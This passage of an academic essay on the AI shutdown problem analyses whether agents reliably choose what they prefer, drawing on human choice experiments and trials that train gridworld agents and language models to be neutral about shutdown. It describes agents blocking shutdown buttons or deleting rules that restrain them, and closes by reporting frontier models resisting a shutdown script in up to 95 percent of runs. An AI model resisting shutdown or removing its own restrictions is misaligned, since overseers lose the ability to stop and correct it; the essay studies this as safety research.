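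The hardest cases for Hausman are those in which people follow a rule *because* of what they prefer. Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. But if both act as if they preferred to cooperate, each gets 3 instead of 1. Peacock, in *Conclusion*, notes that Sen's account of commitment closely resembles his account of acting on such an "as-if" ranking, and reports Sen's point that the players satisfy their true preferences better if they follow the moral rule. This point is hard to express if we count the rule as part of their preferences, since their original preferences explain why the rule is worth having. An AI agent could follow a rule of leaving its shutdown button alone for a similar reason, for instance because people will only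 run agents that they can turn off.

Hausman's reply also affects the rest of the theorem. In later work, Sen describes a dinner guest who takes an apple when the basket holds two but politely takes nothing when only one is left. If we count her manners as part of her preferences, she ranks an apple above nothing when there are two apples and below nothing when there is one, which violates Option Set Independence. We can avoid the violation by describing her options more finely, so that taking the last apple is a different option from taking one of two. Thornley's trajectories have enough detail to allow this. She then has a preference about what she does as well as what she gets. Such a preference causes no problem in the dinner example, but Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation excludes it when the action is touching a shutdown button.

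### Keeping to a plan

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen defends what he calls resolute choice, in which an agent makes a plan and keeps to it even at points where another action would look better if considered afresh.

Suppose Ulysses assigns a value of 10 to hearing the Sirens and sailing safely past untied, 8 to hearing them while tied uncomfortably to the mast, and 0 to being wrecked on the rocks. He knows that their song will make him want to steer towards them. If he expects to act on that desire, his best option is to have himself tied up, which gets him 8. If he is resolute, he plans to sail straight on, does so, and gets 10.

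We could say that, while the Sirens are singing, Ulysses prefers to steer towards them but sails on anyway, so he doesn't choose what he prefers. Or we could say that, having planned to sail on, he prefers to do so. He then chooses what he prefers, but his preference between the same two courses depends on his earlier plan. Thornley reports that some philosophers call resolute choice irrational because, they argue, preferences between options shouldn't depend on what has happened in the past. This objection assumes the second description. It doesn't apply if Ulysses acts against an unchanged preference, although he can then be criticised for knowingly doing what he prefers less.

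Thornley's framework allows some plan-dependent preferences. A trajectory includes the agent's earlier actions, so if Ulysses announces his plan to the crew, he can prefer trajectories in which he does what he announced. A silent plan is harder to accommodate, because it leaves no trace in the states of the environment or in his actions. He would have to rank the same two trajectories one way if he had made the plan and another way if he hadn't.

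Thornley uses resolute choice to protect agents with incomplete preferences from bad sequences of trades, and this doesn't require them to act against their preferences. In the earlier example, a customer can swap her mint choc chip for pistachio and then the pistachio for plain mint. If she plans never to end up with plain mint, she refuses the last swap every time. This is compatible with the linking assumption, which only excludes options that an agent disprefers, because she has no preference between pistachio and plain mint. But always refusing conflicts with the second clause of Maximality, on which agents choose stochastically among the options that the first clause leaves. The behavioural definition removes this conflict, because an agent that always refuses plain mint in favour of pistachio counts as preferring pistachio. However, she would then have acquired that preference by giving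 up her mint choc chip, so it would depend on the past.

### An agent with a rule never to touch its button

Suppose engineers train an agent never to touch its shutdown button. Based on outcomes alone, it rates Prevent at 9.5 and Leave at 5, like the agent in the earlier example, but it always chooses Leave.

If the rule counts as a preference, as Hausman would say, the agent ranks trajectories in which it touches the button below otherwise identical ones in which it doesn't, and so violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, one of the six conditions. If the rule doesn't count as a preference, the agent can satisfy all six conditions and prefer Prevent but not choose it, which violates the assumed link between preference and choice. Either way, the First Theorem fails to predict what the agent does.

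An engineer who checked only the six conditions would find this agent only if its rule were described as a preference. If she added the linking assumption as a seventh condition, she would find the agent whether or not the rule were described that way.

Describing the agent as following a rule against manipulating the button, rather than as having an aversion to it, doesn't make the agent any safer. Thornley worries that a trained aversion might cover only the methods penalised in training, and the same worry applies to a rule. One reason for the worry is that there seems to be no simple formula for what counts as manipulating the button. In his 2025 paper, he gives the example that an agent is resisting shutdown if it avoids early shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying its user.

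He also doubts that the aversion would be strong enough. Suppose the agent's aversion to touching the button lowers the value of Prevent by 6. Prevent is then worth 3.5, less than Leave, so the agent leaves the button alone throughout training. If it later finds an opportunity that makes carrying on worth 100, Leave is worth 50 and Prevent is worth 95 minus 6, or 89, so the agent tries to block the button. If we deny that the rule is a preference, we can't do this subtraction, but we face the same uncertainty. In training, the agent followed the rule when breaking it would have gained 4.5, but we don't know whether it would still do so when breaking it would gain 45.

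The descriptions do lead us to expect different behavior from the agent *before* it reaches the button. Suppose that one step earlier it can delete the rule, and that it acts on its preferences everywhere except at the button. If the rule isn't a preference, the agent compares 9.5 without the rule to 5 with it, and deletes it. It would even give up something worth 4 to do so. If the rule is a preference, with the same penalty of 6, the agent expects that deleting it would lead to touching the button. That outcome is worth only 3.5 to it now, so it keeps the rule. A failure of the link between preference and choice that occurs only at the button is therefore fragile in a capable agent, which may act on its preferences earlier to remove whatever would later stop it. The same applies to the software filter. An engineer could learn more about which description fits her agent from how it treats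 its own restrictions than from watching it leave the button alone.

### Preferring to comply once asked

Thorstad's criticism of the First Theorem concerns agents that people have asked to shut down. He argues that the theorem describes only an agent's unconditional preferences. In his example, his dog has an unconditional preference for eating the food, but a conditional preference for dropping it when told to.

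Thorstad adds a step before the shutdown-influencing state, in which a person may ask the agent to shut down. If the agent takes the request as a sign of danger, even weak evidence can make it prefer shutting down. Suppose carrying on is normally worth 10 to the agent, a catastrophe is worth −1000, and shutting down is worth 0. The agent prefers shutting down once it thinks a catastrophe is more than about 1 percent likely. The request also becomes part of the trajectory, so an agent that respects people's wishes can be indifferent to manipulating a button that nobody has mentioned, but not to manipulating one after a request.

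If the agent treats the request as evidence, it can satisfy all six conditions and choose Cause. Thornley would count this as a failure, but Thorstad drops the requirement that agents not bring about their own shutdown, since he sees nothing wrong with an agent encouraging it when its actions would lead to catastrophe. If the agent complies out of respect, it violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Thorstad accepts that neither point helps with an agent that cares little about what people want. But he thinks anyone who expects such agents has to argue for that, and notes that his dog sometimes disobeys him but won't kill him.

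None of this is an objection to the linking assumption. Thorstad does not include it in his list of six assumptions, and the principles he mentions as challenged by other philosophers are Backward Induction, Independence, Transitivity and the condition Thornley calls Option Set Independence. His own argument depends on the linking assumption, because he claims that the dog prefers to drop the food once asked and infers from this that it will. A dog trainer might say that the dog still prefers to eat the food and obeys out of training. In that case, the dog would be a counterexample to the linking assumption and would give us no reason to doubt that agents are indifferent to how they treat their buttons.

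Thorstad's description also leaves a problem that gets worse if agents reliably choose what they prefer. A dog that would rather drop his food than disobey may like eating undisturbed best of all, and so prefer not to be asked. If he reliably acts on that preference too, he will learn to take his food out of earshot. An agent that complies with requests only out of respect could have the same reason to avoid receiving them, whereas one that treats requests as evidence of a danger it wants to avoid would have a reason to listen.

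## Experiments on human choice and models of noisy choice

Psychologists and economists have tested the link between preference and choice by offering people the same choice more than once. If someone prefers one of two bets and reliably chooses what she prefers, she should pick the same bet every time, but most people in these experiments sometimes switch.

### The same bets on different occasions

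In *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (1951), Mosteller and Nogee wanted to measure how much money was worth to people. In their experiment, which they ran in 1948 and 1949 (Moscati 2016), they offered subjects bets, repeated each offer several times, and recorded how often each subject accepted (Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method*, 1964). Someone who reliably acted on a fixed preference would have accepted a given bet either always or never. Subjects accepted some bets only part of the time, and Mosteller and Nogee counted a subject as indifferent to a bet if he accepted it half the time. They still concluded that their results supported expected utility theory.

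Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked people to make the same 100 choices between pairs of lotteries on two separate occasions. They used the answers to compare expected utility theory with several more general theories. In all of these theories, a person with a given ranking makes the same choice every time, so Hey and Orme had to add random errors to the theories to fit them to the answers.

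More recent work measures how often people switch. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, gave participants 50 pairs of gambles four times each. They excluded 11 of the 166 participants for often choosing gambles that were clearly worse. The other 155 made the same choice in 80.7 percent of comparisons between two repetitions. We would expect this rate if each person picked her usual gamble about 89 percent of the time. Repeating the gambles in the same order didn't make people more consistent, so the order of the questions doesn't explain the switching.

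Spicer and colleagues found that participants became more consistent with practice but didn't choose the gamble with the higher expected value any more often. Instead, participants increasingly followed simple rules of thumb. So an agent can become more reliable without becoming more likely to choose what is best for it.

The majority choice of a group can be much more stable than the choices of its members. *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023) reports an experiment in which people chose one lottery from each of 91 pairs, at two times. In 48 of the pairs, more than 30 percent of people changed their choice, but the majority choice changed in only 4.

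### The same question three times in a row

A person might change her mind between two choices made weeks or even minutes apart. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, therefore also asked 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, the same question three times in a row, and told them in advance that they would do so. Earlier in the experiment, other questions had separated the repetitions. The experimenters paid each student for one randomly selected round.

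| Type of question | Example | Changed answer, repetitions far apart | Changed answer, repetitions in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| One option is better whatever happens | 98 tokens or 103 tokens | 6% | 0% |
| Easy | Equal chances of 23 and 30, or a 3/4 chance of 5 and a 1/4 chance of 31 | 3% | 6% |
| Hard | A 3/4 chance of 38 and a 1/4 chance of 77, or equal chances of 16 and 94 | 90% | 70% |

Each percentage is the share of subjects who changed their answer to at least one question of that type. Across all questions, 90 percent of subjects changed at least one answer when the repetitions were far apart, and 71 percent did when they were in a row.

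In one round for each question, Agranov and Ortoleva let subjects pay one token for a simulated coin flip to choose between the two lotteries, and 29 percent did so at least once. Higher stakes didn't make people noticeably more consistent. When 26 students at the California Institute of Technology answered one hard question three times for ten times the money, half changed their answer, compared with 45 percent for that question in the main experiment.

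### Error, changing preferences or a liking for randomising

People with a stable ranking might switch because they sometimes choose the lower-ranked option by mistake. This is the only common explanation in which they violate the linking assumption.

Her preferences might instead change with her mood or with what she happens to notice. She would still choose what she prefers each time, so she would satisfy the assumption, but we couldn't use today's preference to predict tomorrow's choice. An agent like this would try to block its shutdown button on days when it wanted to keep running, and might try to get the button pressed on other days.

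Agranov and Ortoleva argue that neither explanation fits most of their subjects. They assume that when a question is repeated immediately, a person's mood hasn't changed and she doesn't think the question through again. The response times support the second assumption, since subjects typically took 7 seconds over a hard question the first time and 2 seconds after that. On these assumptions, mistakes and changing moods should produce switching only when the repetitions are far apart. That was true of 23 percent of subjects, while 61 percent switched in both parts. Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most people randomise on purpose. In a questionnaire, 79 percent of those who had switched in the later part said they did so deliberately, often to hedge or to diversify. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their data would also fit preferences that fluctuate from one question to the next.

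Hedging is a strange reason to alternate between two lotteries here, because subjects were paid for only one round. Someone who alternates still ends up with one of the lotteries, and an expected utility maximiser can't do better by alternating than by always choosing the better one. But a person who prefers a mixture of two lotteries, X and Y, to either one is choosing what she prefers when she alternates. If she prefers a half chance of each to X for certain, Better Chances implies that she prefers Y to X. If she also prefers the mixture to Y for certain, it implies that she prefers X to Y. She can't have both preferences, so she instead violates Better Chances, one of Thornley's six conditions, and his First Theorem doesn't apply to her.

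Researchers disagree about how common this preference for mixtures is. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the switching and found that task difficulty didn't explain it. People switched more when prominent features of the lotteries, such as the chances of extreme outcomes, conflicted. Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, designed an experiment to separate possible reasons for choosing mixtures. Stochastic choice explained most of the results, while a preference for mixtures and incomplete preferences each explained only a small part.

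People might also switch because they don't prefer either option, in which case the linking assumption allows either choice. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) tests a version of this idea with choices repeated over five rounds. If a person chooses A in some rounds and B in others, the paper counts both as acceptable to her, then checks whether her choices as a whole fit utility maximisation. But if we interpreted every switch this way, we would find indifference almost everywhere. Only one of Agranov and Ortoleva's subjects gave indifference as the reason for switching. A preferential gap is harder to rule out, because it can exist between lotteries of quite different value. To test for one, experimenters could add a token to every outcome of one lottery and see whether people still switched.

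The hard questions are a poor guide to shutdown-influencing states. For an agent that meets the six conditions and wants to carry on, Prevent and Leave lead to the same two outcomes, and Prevent gives a better chance of the one it prefers. So the choice is more like choosing between 103 tokens and 98 than like a hard question. When Agranov and Ortoleva asked that question three times in a row, all 80 subjects chose 103 tokens every time. This supports the linking assumption where the First Theorem needs it, provided that the agent notices that one option is better. It doesn't establish that the probability of choosing the worse option is exactly 0, which no finite number of trials could do.

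### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

*Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) compared people's choices between bets with the prices they put on them, whereas the experiments described so far collected the same kind of answer each time. Lichtenstein and Slovic asked 173 male undergraduates to choose between pairs of imaginary bets with similar expected values. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 0.99 chance of winning $4 and a 0.01 chance of losing $1, and the riskier bet gave a 0.33 chance of winning $16 and a 0.67 chance of losing $2. About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each.

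In an experiment by Lichtenstein and Slovic, 173 students chose between a safer bet and a long shot in several pairs, and also set a selling price for each bet. They chose the safer bet about half the time, but asked a higher price for the long shot 88 percent of the time. Of the students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. The opposite pattern, choosing the long shot but asking more for the safer bet, occurred in only 3 percent of cases. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little, whereas they have no such starting point when they choose.

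The reversals persisted when the experimenters played the bets for real money. In that version, 14 students made each choice and named each price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last one. They still chose the safer bet and put a higher price on the long shot 32 percent of the time, and did the opposite 5 percent of the time. David Grether and Charles Plott brought these findings to the attention of their fellow economists in 1979.

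Braga (2003) says in *Preference Reversal* that the reversals seem to imply either that people's preferences are intransitive or that their preferences depend on how we ask about them. Suppose a student chooses the safer bet over the long shot, but would sell the safer bet for $4 and the long shot for $5. If these prices show what the bets are worth to her, she is indifferent between the long shot and $5, and between the safer bet and $4. Since she prefers $5 to $4, transitivity implies that she prefers the long shot, which she didn't choose.

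Noise can also make choices and prices disagree even when preferences are stable. Suppose someone prefers a safer bet to a long shot. She chooses the safer bet 90 percent of the time, but prices it higher only 60 percent of the time because pricing is harder. If her errors are independent, she chooses the safer bet and prices the long shot higher 36 percent of the time, but chooses the long shot and prices the safer bet higher only 6 percent of the time. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 323 earlier experiments in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*. They assumed only that noise was symmetric and, in their strictest test, that there were limits on how people could differ. They could statistically reject stable preferences in just 20 percent of the experiments.

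This explanation fits the 1971 results poorly. If each student was more likely than not to price her preferred bet higher, at least three quarters of the preferences must have been for the long shot, and students must have chosen the safer bet in more than a third of those cases. Yet when students chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher, they had rated the strength of their preference for the safer bet at 3.1 out of 4 on average.

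O'Donoghue and colleagues also find more instability in preferences when they have choices and prices from the same people. Assuming that preferences and noise are normally distributed, they reject stable preferences in about 80 percent of 84 groups of data. But people were more cautious when choosing in about half the groups and more cautious when pricing in the rest.

Preference reversals raise a problem for the shutdown argument that random error doesn't. An engineer might find out how much energy an agent would give up to lower the chance that the shutdown button is pressed, and infer that the agent prefers Prevent to Leave. But if the agent's choices systematically differ from the preferences implied by what it would give up, it might still choose Leave when it has both options, however many times the engineer repeats the choice.

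### Preferring what one chooses more than half the time

Economists have responded to inconsistent choices by weakening the link between preference and choice. In an approach Gerard Debreu developed in 1958, a person prefers whichever of two options she chooses more than half the time. Similarly, in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method*, a person who chooses repeatedly under identical conditions picks the action with the higher expected utility more than half the time.

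Under this majority link, an agent that chooses Prevent over Leave 99 times in 100 prefers Prevent. That matches common sense, whereas on Thornley's definition the agent has no preference. But an agent that chooses Prevent 51 times in 100 also counts as preferring it. The majority link also doesn't determine what an agent will do with three options, even if we know all its preferences between pairs. Suppose an agent's ranking changes from day to day and it always chooses the action it currently ranks highest.

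| Share of days | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Leave | Prevent | Cause |
| 35% | Cause | Prevent | Leave |
| 30% | Prevent | Leave | Cause |

The agent chooses Prevent 65 percent of the time when the only alternative is Leave, and also when the only alternative is Cause. By the majority link, it prefers Prevent to both. But when all three actions are available, it chooses Prevent only 30 percent of the time, less often than it chooses Leave or Cause.

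The six conditions would exclude this example if the agent met them every day. An agent that meets them and has a preference about its button ranks Leave in the middle, so its ranking is either Prevent, Leave, Cause or the reverse. If it has the first ranking on 65 percent of days, it chooses Prevent 65 percent of the time whether it has two options or three. If an agent switches because of errors, that rate might not stay the same, because its errors with three options could be quite different from its errors with two.

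### The logit model

The logit model also covers larger sets of options, and it makes the probability of a choice depend on how much better one option is than another. Each option's probability is proportional to exp(u/T), where u is the option's utility and T is the temperature. The agent nearly always chooses the best option when T is low, and chooses almost at random when T is very high. Many neural networks use the same formula, called softmax.

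The model belongs to the family of random utility models, which *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) defines by adding a random term to each option's utility. The agent chooses the option with the highest total. If the random terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, the result is the logit model.

In the running example, Prevent is worth 9.5, Leave 5 and Cause 0.5. At temperature 1, the exponentials are about 13,360, 148 and 1.6, which add up to about 13,510. The agent therefore chooses Prevent with probability 13,360/13,510, or about 0.99. The last column of the table gives the chance that someone presses the button if the agent's beliefs are accurate.

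| Temperature | Prevent | Leave | Cause | Chance of a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.989 | 0.011 | 0.0001 | 0.055 |
| 5 | 0.636 | 0.259 | 0.105 | 0.261 |
| 20 | 0.411 | 0.328 | 0.262 | 0.433 |

The effect of the temperature depends on the scale of the utilities. If we multiplied all the utilities by 5, an agent at temperature 5 would behave as this one does at temperature 1. So a noisy agent would block its shutdown button much more reliably if carrying on became five times as valuable to it.

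The logit model predicts that people switch most when two options are nearly equal in value, but people don't follow this pattern closely. Spicer and colleagues found more switching between gambles with similar expected values, as the model predicts. But Agranov and Ortoleva chose questions that separate closeness in value from difficulty of the choice. When the repetitions were far apart, only 6 percent of their subjects switched between a certain 17 tokens and an even chance of 17 or 18, where the expected values differ by half a token. In one of the hard questions, the expected values differed by 7.25 tokens and 48 percent switched. No single temperature fits both results if utility is roughly proportional to money.

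The logit model could therefore underestimate how reliably an agent prevents shutdown. In the earlier case, Prevent was worth 5.01 and Leave 5. Under the model, an agent at temperature 1 choosing between these two would choose Prevent 50.25 percent of the time. But an agent that recognised Prevent as the better option, as people recognised that 103 tokens were better than 98, might choose it every time.

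The model's probabilities also depend on how we count the options. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to take a taxi or a red bus, and then the bus company paints half its buses blue. If she values red and blue buses equally, her probability of taking the taxi falls to one in three under the model, although the paint shouldn't matter to her. Debreu raised this kind of objection in 1960. Similarly, dividing Leave into a hundred equally good ways of ignoring the button would lower the probability of Prevent at temperature 1 from 0.99 to 0.47.

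### One choice and many choices

The agent at temperature 5 chooses Prevent only 64 percent of the time, but over five independent occasions it would try to block its button at least once with probability more than 0.99.

Repetition is also a problem for an agent that prefers to allow shutdown. Suppose it resists by mistake in 1 percent of choices. If the choices are independent, the probability that it never resists in 100 of them is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent, so it has about a 63 percent chance of resisting at least once. To reduce that chance to 1 percent, its error rate would have to be about one in 10,000 choices.

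These calculations depend on the choices being independent, and the explanations for human switching suggest different patterns. If an agent resists because its preferences change with its circumstances, it might never resist in 99 kinds of situation and always resist in the hundredth. If its choices were spread evenly over all 100, it would resist in 1 percent of them, but an engineer who tested only the first 99 would see no failures. Repeating her tests would help her detect random errors, but she would have to vary the situation to find this failure.

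## Experiments with trained agents and language models

Researchers can often read an artificial agent's choice probabilities directly, because many agents compute a probability for every available action before they act. Psychologists have to estimate a person's choice probabilities from a few repetitions of the same choice. Researchers also decide how to train the agent, and training strongly affects whether its choices are deterministic.

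### Why training can lead to either kind of choice

If an agent can observe everything that affects its reward, at least one of its optimal policies is deterministic. In each situation, either one action is best or several tie for best, so the agent loses nothing by always taking the same best action. Ordinary training therefore tends to push agents towards deterministic choice.

An agent that can't observe everything may do better by choosing at random. Suppose a robot with no memory has to get out of two rooms that look the same to it. The exit is on the left in one room and on the right in the other, and a wrong turn leaves the robot where it was. If it always turns left, it never leaves the room with the exit on the right. If it chooses left or right at random with equal probability, it gets out of either room in two attempts on average.

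Some learning methods estimate how much reward each action will bring and then take the action with the highest estimate. Thornley and colleagues point out that standard versions of these methods can't learn to choose at random. Softmax, the formula behind the logit model, can turn the estimates into probabilities, but they reject it because every action would keep a noticeable probability. An agent built that way could rank its actions correctly and still sometimes take one it ranked lower, so it would violate the linking assumption by design. Thornley and colleagues instead use a method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, which can bring some of them close to 0 while leaving others near one half.

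### Agents that choose at random how long to run

Thornley and colleagues wanted agents that choose randomly between trajectory lengths but reliably pursue their goal within each length. They trained simple agents in a gridworld, a small board with walls and coins of different values. In their main example, a run ends after four steps unless the agent enters a cell with a button that delays shutdown by four steps. The best coin the agent can reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one.

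The agent plays the same gridworld 64 times in a row and can't tell which run it is in. Its reward for a coin is the coin's value divided by the maximum total value it could have collected in a run of that length, multiplied by λ^(n − (i − 1)/k). Here i is the number of the current run, n is the number of earlier runs of the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and λ is 0.9. In the first run the multiplier is 1. After ten long runs and no short ones, it is about 0.59 for another long run and about 1.69 for a short one.

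An agent that always made long runs and collected the best coin would earn about 19 over the 64 runs. If it instead chose each length with equal probability, it would earn about 67. Strict alternation would earn nearly as much, but it requires an agent to tell its runs apart. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises this reward chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as possible within each length.

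They score agents on both. Usefulness is the average share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length of its run. Neutrality is the entropy measure described earlier, which is 1 for an even split between two lengths and 0 for a deterministic choice. (It shares its name with the condition that an agent never makes a sacrifice to shift probability between lengths, but it measures only how random the choice of length is.)

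Ten agents trained with an ordinary reward for coins learned to press the delay button almost every time. Their average Neutrality was 0.20, the score of an agent that picks one length about 97 percent of the time. Ten agents trained with the new reward averaged 0.995, equivalent to a split of roughly 54 to 46. Usefulness was 0.94 for the ordinary agents and 0.90 for the others. Training can therefore make an agent reliable in some choices and not in others, since the agents with the new reward chose their length almost at random but still reliably went for the best coin they could reach.

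Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, repeated the experiment with neural networks. They trained agents on 976 gridworlds, using two common learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 others with layouts they had never seen.

| Algorithm and reward | Neutrality on new gridworlds | Usefulness on new gridworlds |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
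| PPO, reward that falls with repetition | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, reward that falls with repetition | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The scores of about 0.75 are harder to interpret than the near-perfect ones. An agent gets 0.75 if it picks one of two lengths 79 percent of the time in every gridworld, or if it picks each length equally often in three quarters of the gridworlds and always picks the same one in each of the rest. By the behavioural definition, the agent has preferences between lengths only in the second case.

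The agents with the ordinary reward chose their length with a probability extremely close to 1, even in gridworlds that were new to them, but collected only about two thirds of the coin value available for that length. If we infer their preferences from what they were rewarded for, they regularly failed to choose what they preferred, whereas inferring their preferences from their choices implies that they preferred poor routes. Cullen and colleagues suspect that these agents had overfitted to the training gridworlds, where they did better than the other agents, and that some randomness protects against this.

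Training for random choice also depends on the rewards for the two lengths being roughly equal, which is why the formula divides by the most the agent could have collected. Developers may not know that maximum for real tasks, so Thornley and colleagues tested training without the division, keeping one coin's value at 1 and varying the other's. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10, but an agent that scores 0.5 can still choose one length 89 percent of the time. It is less clear that such an agent would refuse to give something up to change the odds.

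### The coins that neutral agents miss

Thorstad objects that Usefulness does not reflect a loss of performance. Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run or a coin worth 4 in a long one. An agent that always chooses the long run collects 4 each time, while a neutral agent, which chooses each run half the time, collects 3 on average. Both have a Usefulness of 1, because each collects everything available in the time it has. If the larger coin were worth 100, the averages would be 100 and 51. Thorstad notes that we can make the loss as large as we like by putting more coins within reach of the longer run.

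The neutral agents' higher Usefulness scores in new gridworlds don't resolve his objection, because the score doesn't compare runs of different lengths. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that "useful" in the ordinary sense is closer to the total number of coins. They don't use the total because an agent could maximise it only by reliably choosing longer runs, which is the preference they want to avoid.

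Cullen and colleagues rely on Thornley's argument that the loss would be smaller outside gridworlds because agents there can rarely choose directly how long they run. An agent would instead choose between lotteries and behave like a person who is certain that she can't affect her chance of dying at any moment. Such a person can still work hard and plan ahead. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested this. Even if they are right, the neutral paperclip agent described earlier still gave up expected paperclips by allowing shutdown, so developers would have to accept some loss for safety.

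### Language models with the same training

In a later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the same researchers trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each of the 2,048 training prompts offered a better and a worse way to do a task in a short time, and a better and a worse way to do it in a long time. They then tested the models on 500 prompts about different kinds of task, taking the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of estimating it from samples.

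After training, the probability that Qwen gave the long options fell from 0.995 to 0.487, and the probability that Llama gave them fell from 0.789 to 0.502. Both trained models gave almost no probability to the worse options. This is close to what the linking assumption predicts if the models' preferences match the ranking used in training.

Thornley's theory also predicts that such models won't give anything up to influence when they shut down. To test this, the researchers wrote 500 prompts with uncertain outcomes. In each, the model could leave its chances of shutdown alone or make a later shutdown more likely. The second option raised its expected score but lowered its score for every length of run, as in the paperclip example.

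| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown | Prompts where influencing was the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 0.62 | 59% |
| Qwen after training | 0.30 | 0.6% |
| Llama before training | 0.42 | 53% |
| Llama after training | 0.23 | 0% |

Training made both models much less likely to influence shutdown in a kind of situation they hadn't seen. It didn't just make them choose at random, which would have moved both averages towards 0.5. But Maximality, the condition that guarantees that a neutral agent acts on its preferences, requires the probability of influencing shutdown to be 0. By that standard, the models either lacked the preference for leaving shutdown alone or didn't reliably act on it.

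Further prompts suggest that the two models learned different things. Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when doing so gave a better score for every length, and was close to even when it made no difference to those scores. Neutrality predicts both results. Llama was reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so gave a better score for every length, so it may have learned a general aversion to influencing its shutdown time.

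In an earlier experiment, Cullen and colleagues gave a smaller Llama model 100 prompts in which it could influence a human overseer to keep running. An ordinarily trained version did so 91 percent of the time, and a version trained to choose lengths at random did so 47 percent of the time. This result is weaker evidence for Neutrality, because a model that had only learned to answer at random would score about the same.

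### Temperature

The two measures in the table above correspond to two ways of running the same model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax. The temperature works as in the logit model, and whoever runs the language model can usually set it. At temperature 0, by convention, the model always picks the token with the highest score.

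If a model must answer with a single letter and, at temperature 1, gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, it would choose A about 60 percent of the time at temperature 2, about 84 percent at temperature 0.5, and every time at temperature 0. For the same reason, if the trained Qwen model had to pick one of the listed answers, it would influence its shutdown on about 30 percent of the test prompts at temperature 1 but on fewer than 1 percent at temperature 0.

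By Thornley's definition, the model in the example prefers A to B at temperature 0 and lacks a preference at temperature 1, although the network is the same. This is less odd if the preference belongs to the whole deployed system, including its settings, since that is the system people may need to shut down. If we instead treat the network's scores as its ranking of the answers, the temperature determines how reliably the system acts on that ranking, and the linking assumption is true only at temperature 0.

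Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, which makes the effect of temperature harder to trace. A chance difference in an early sentence can lead two runs of the same prompt to opposite conclusions, and in each run the model may then act on its conclusion almost without fail. Someone who only counted actions would see stochastic choice, but the model would be more like a person whose preferences change from day to day than one who makes mistakes.

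At temperature 0, a model gives the same answer each time it receives the same prompt, but a small change in the wording may change which answer has the highest score. Repeating one prompt therefore provides no more information about the stability of the model's choices than the first answer did.

### What models say they prefer and what they choose

Researchers can also look for evidence of a model's preferences by asking the model, rather than observing its choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) contrasts a model's stated preferences (the principles it gives in answer to general questions) with its revealed preferences (the decisions it makes in detailed scenarios). In humans, the two often differ, partly because people tend to state ideals.

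A decision in an imaginary scenario has no consequences for the model. In the experiments behind *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), however, twenty models from ten providers had to perform the tasks they chose. All twenty had similar preferences, both among questions to answer and among tasks from different occupations. They favoured questions that involved explaining concepts or troubleshooting.

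Such agreement would be very unlikely if the models chose at random. However, each model's choices could still be quite random, since all twenty could favour explanation while each picked it only 60 percent of the time. The linking assumption requires each model to choose its preferred task every time.

*AI Revealed Preferences* also cites research from 2025 in which more capable models stated stronger and more coherent preferences. But it notes that Shen, Clark and Mitra found a substantial gap that same year between the values that language models state and the actions they take. A model's stated preferences could therefore become more coherent without its actions following them any more closely.

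A model that says it would accept shutdown and then resists may have failed to act on its preference, or it may have misreported that preference. Only the first would be a counterexample to the assumption that agents reliably choose what they prefer. The same problem arises with the students who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other.

### Thirteen models and a list of maths problems

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish, in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), tested what models do when a shutdown would interrupt their work. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, and the models ran a command to get each new problem. Partway through, the model received a message that its next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems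 anyway.

According to Thorstad's account of the results, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. When the models were also instructed to comply with shutdown requests, o3 resisted 2 percent of the time and GPT-5 never did, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 percent of the time. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67 percent when the instructions clarified that it should shut down even if this interfered with its task. It fell to 2 percent when Grok 4 was instructed to put shutdown above any other instruction.

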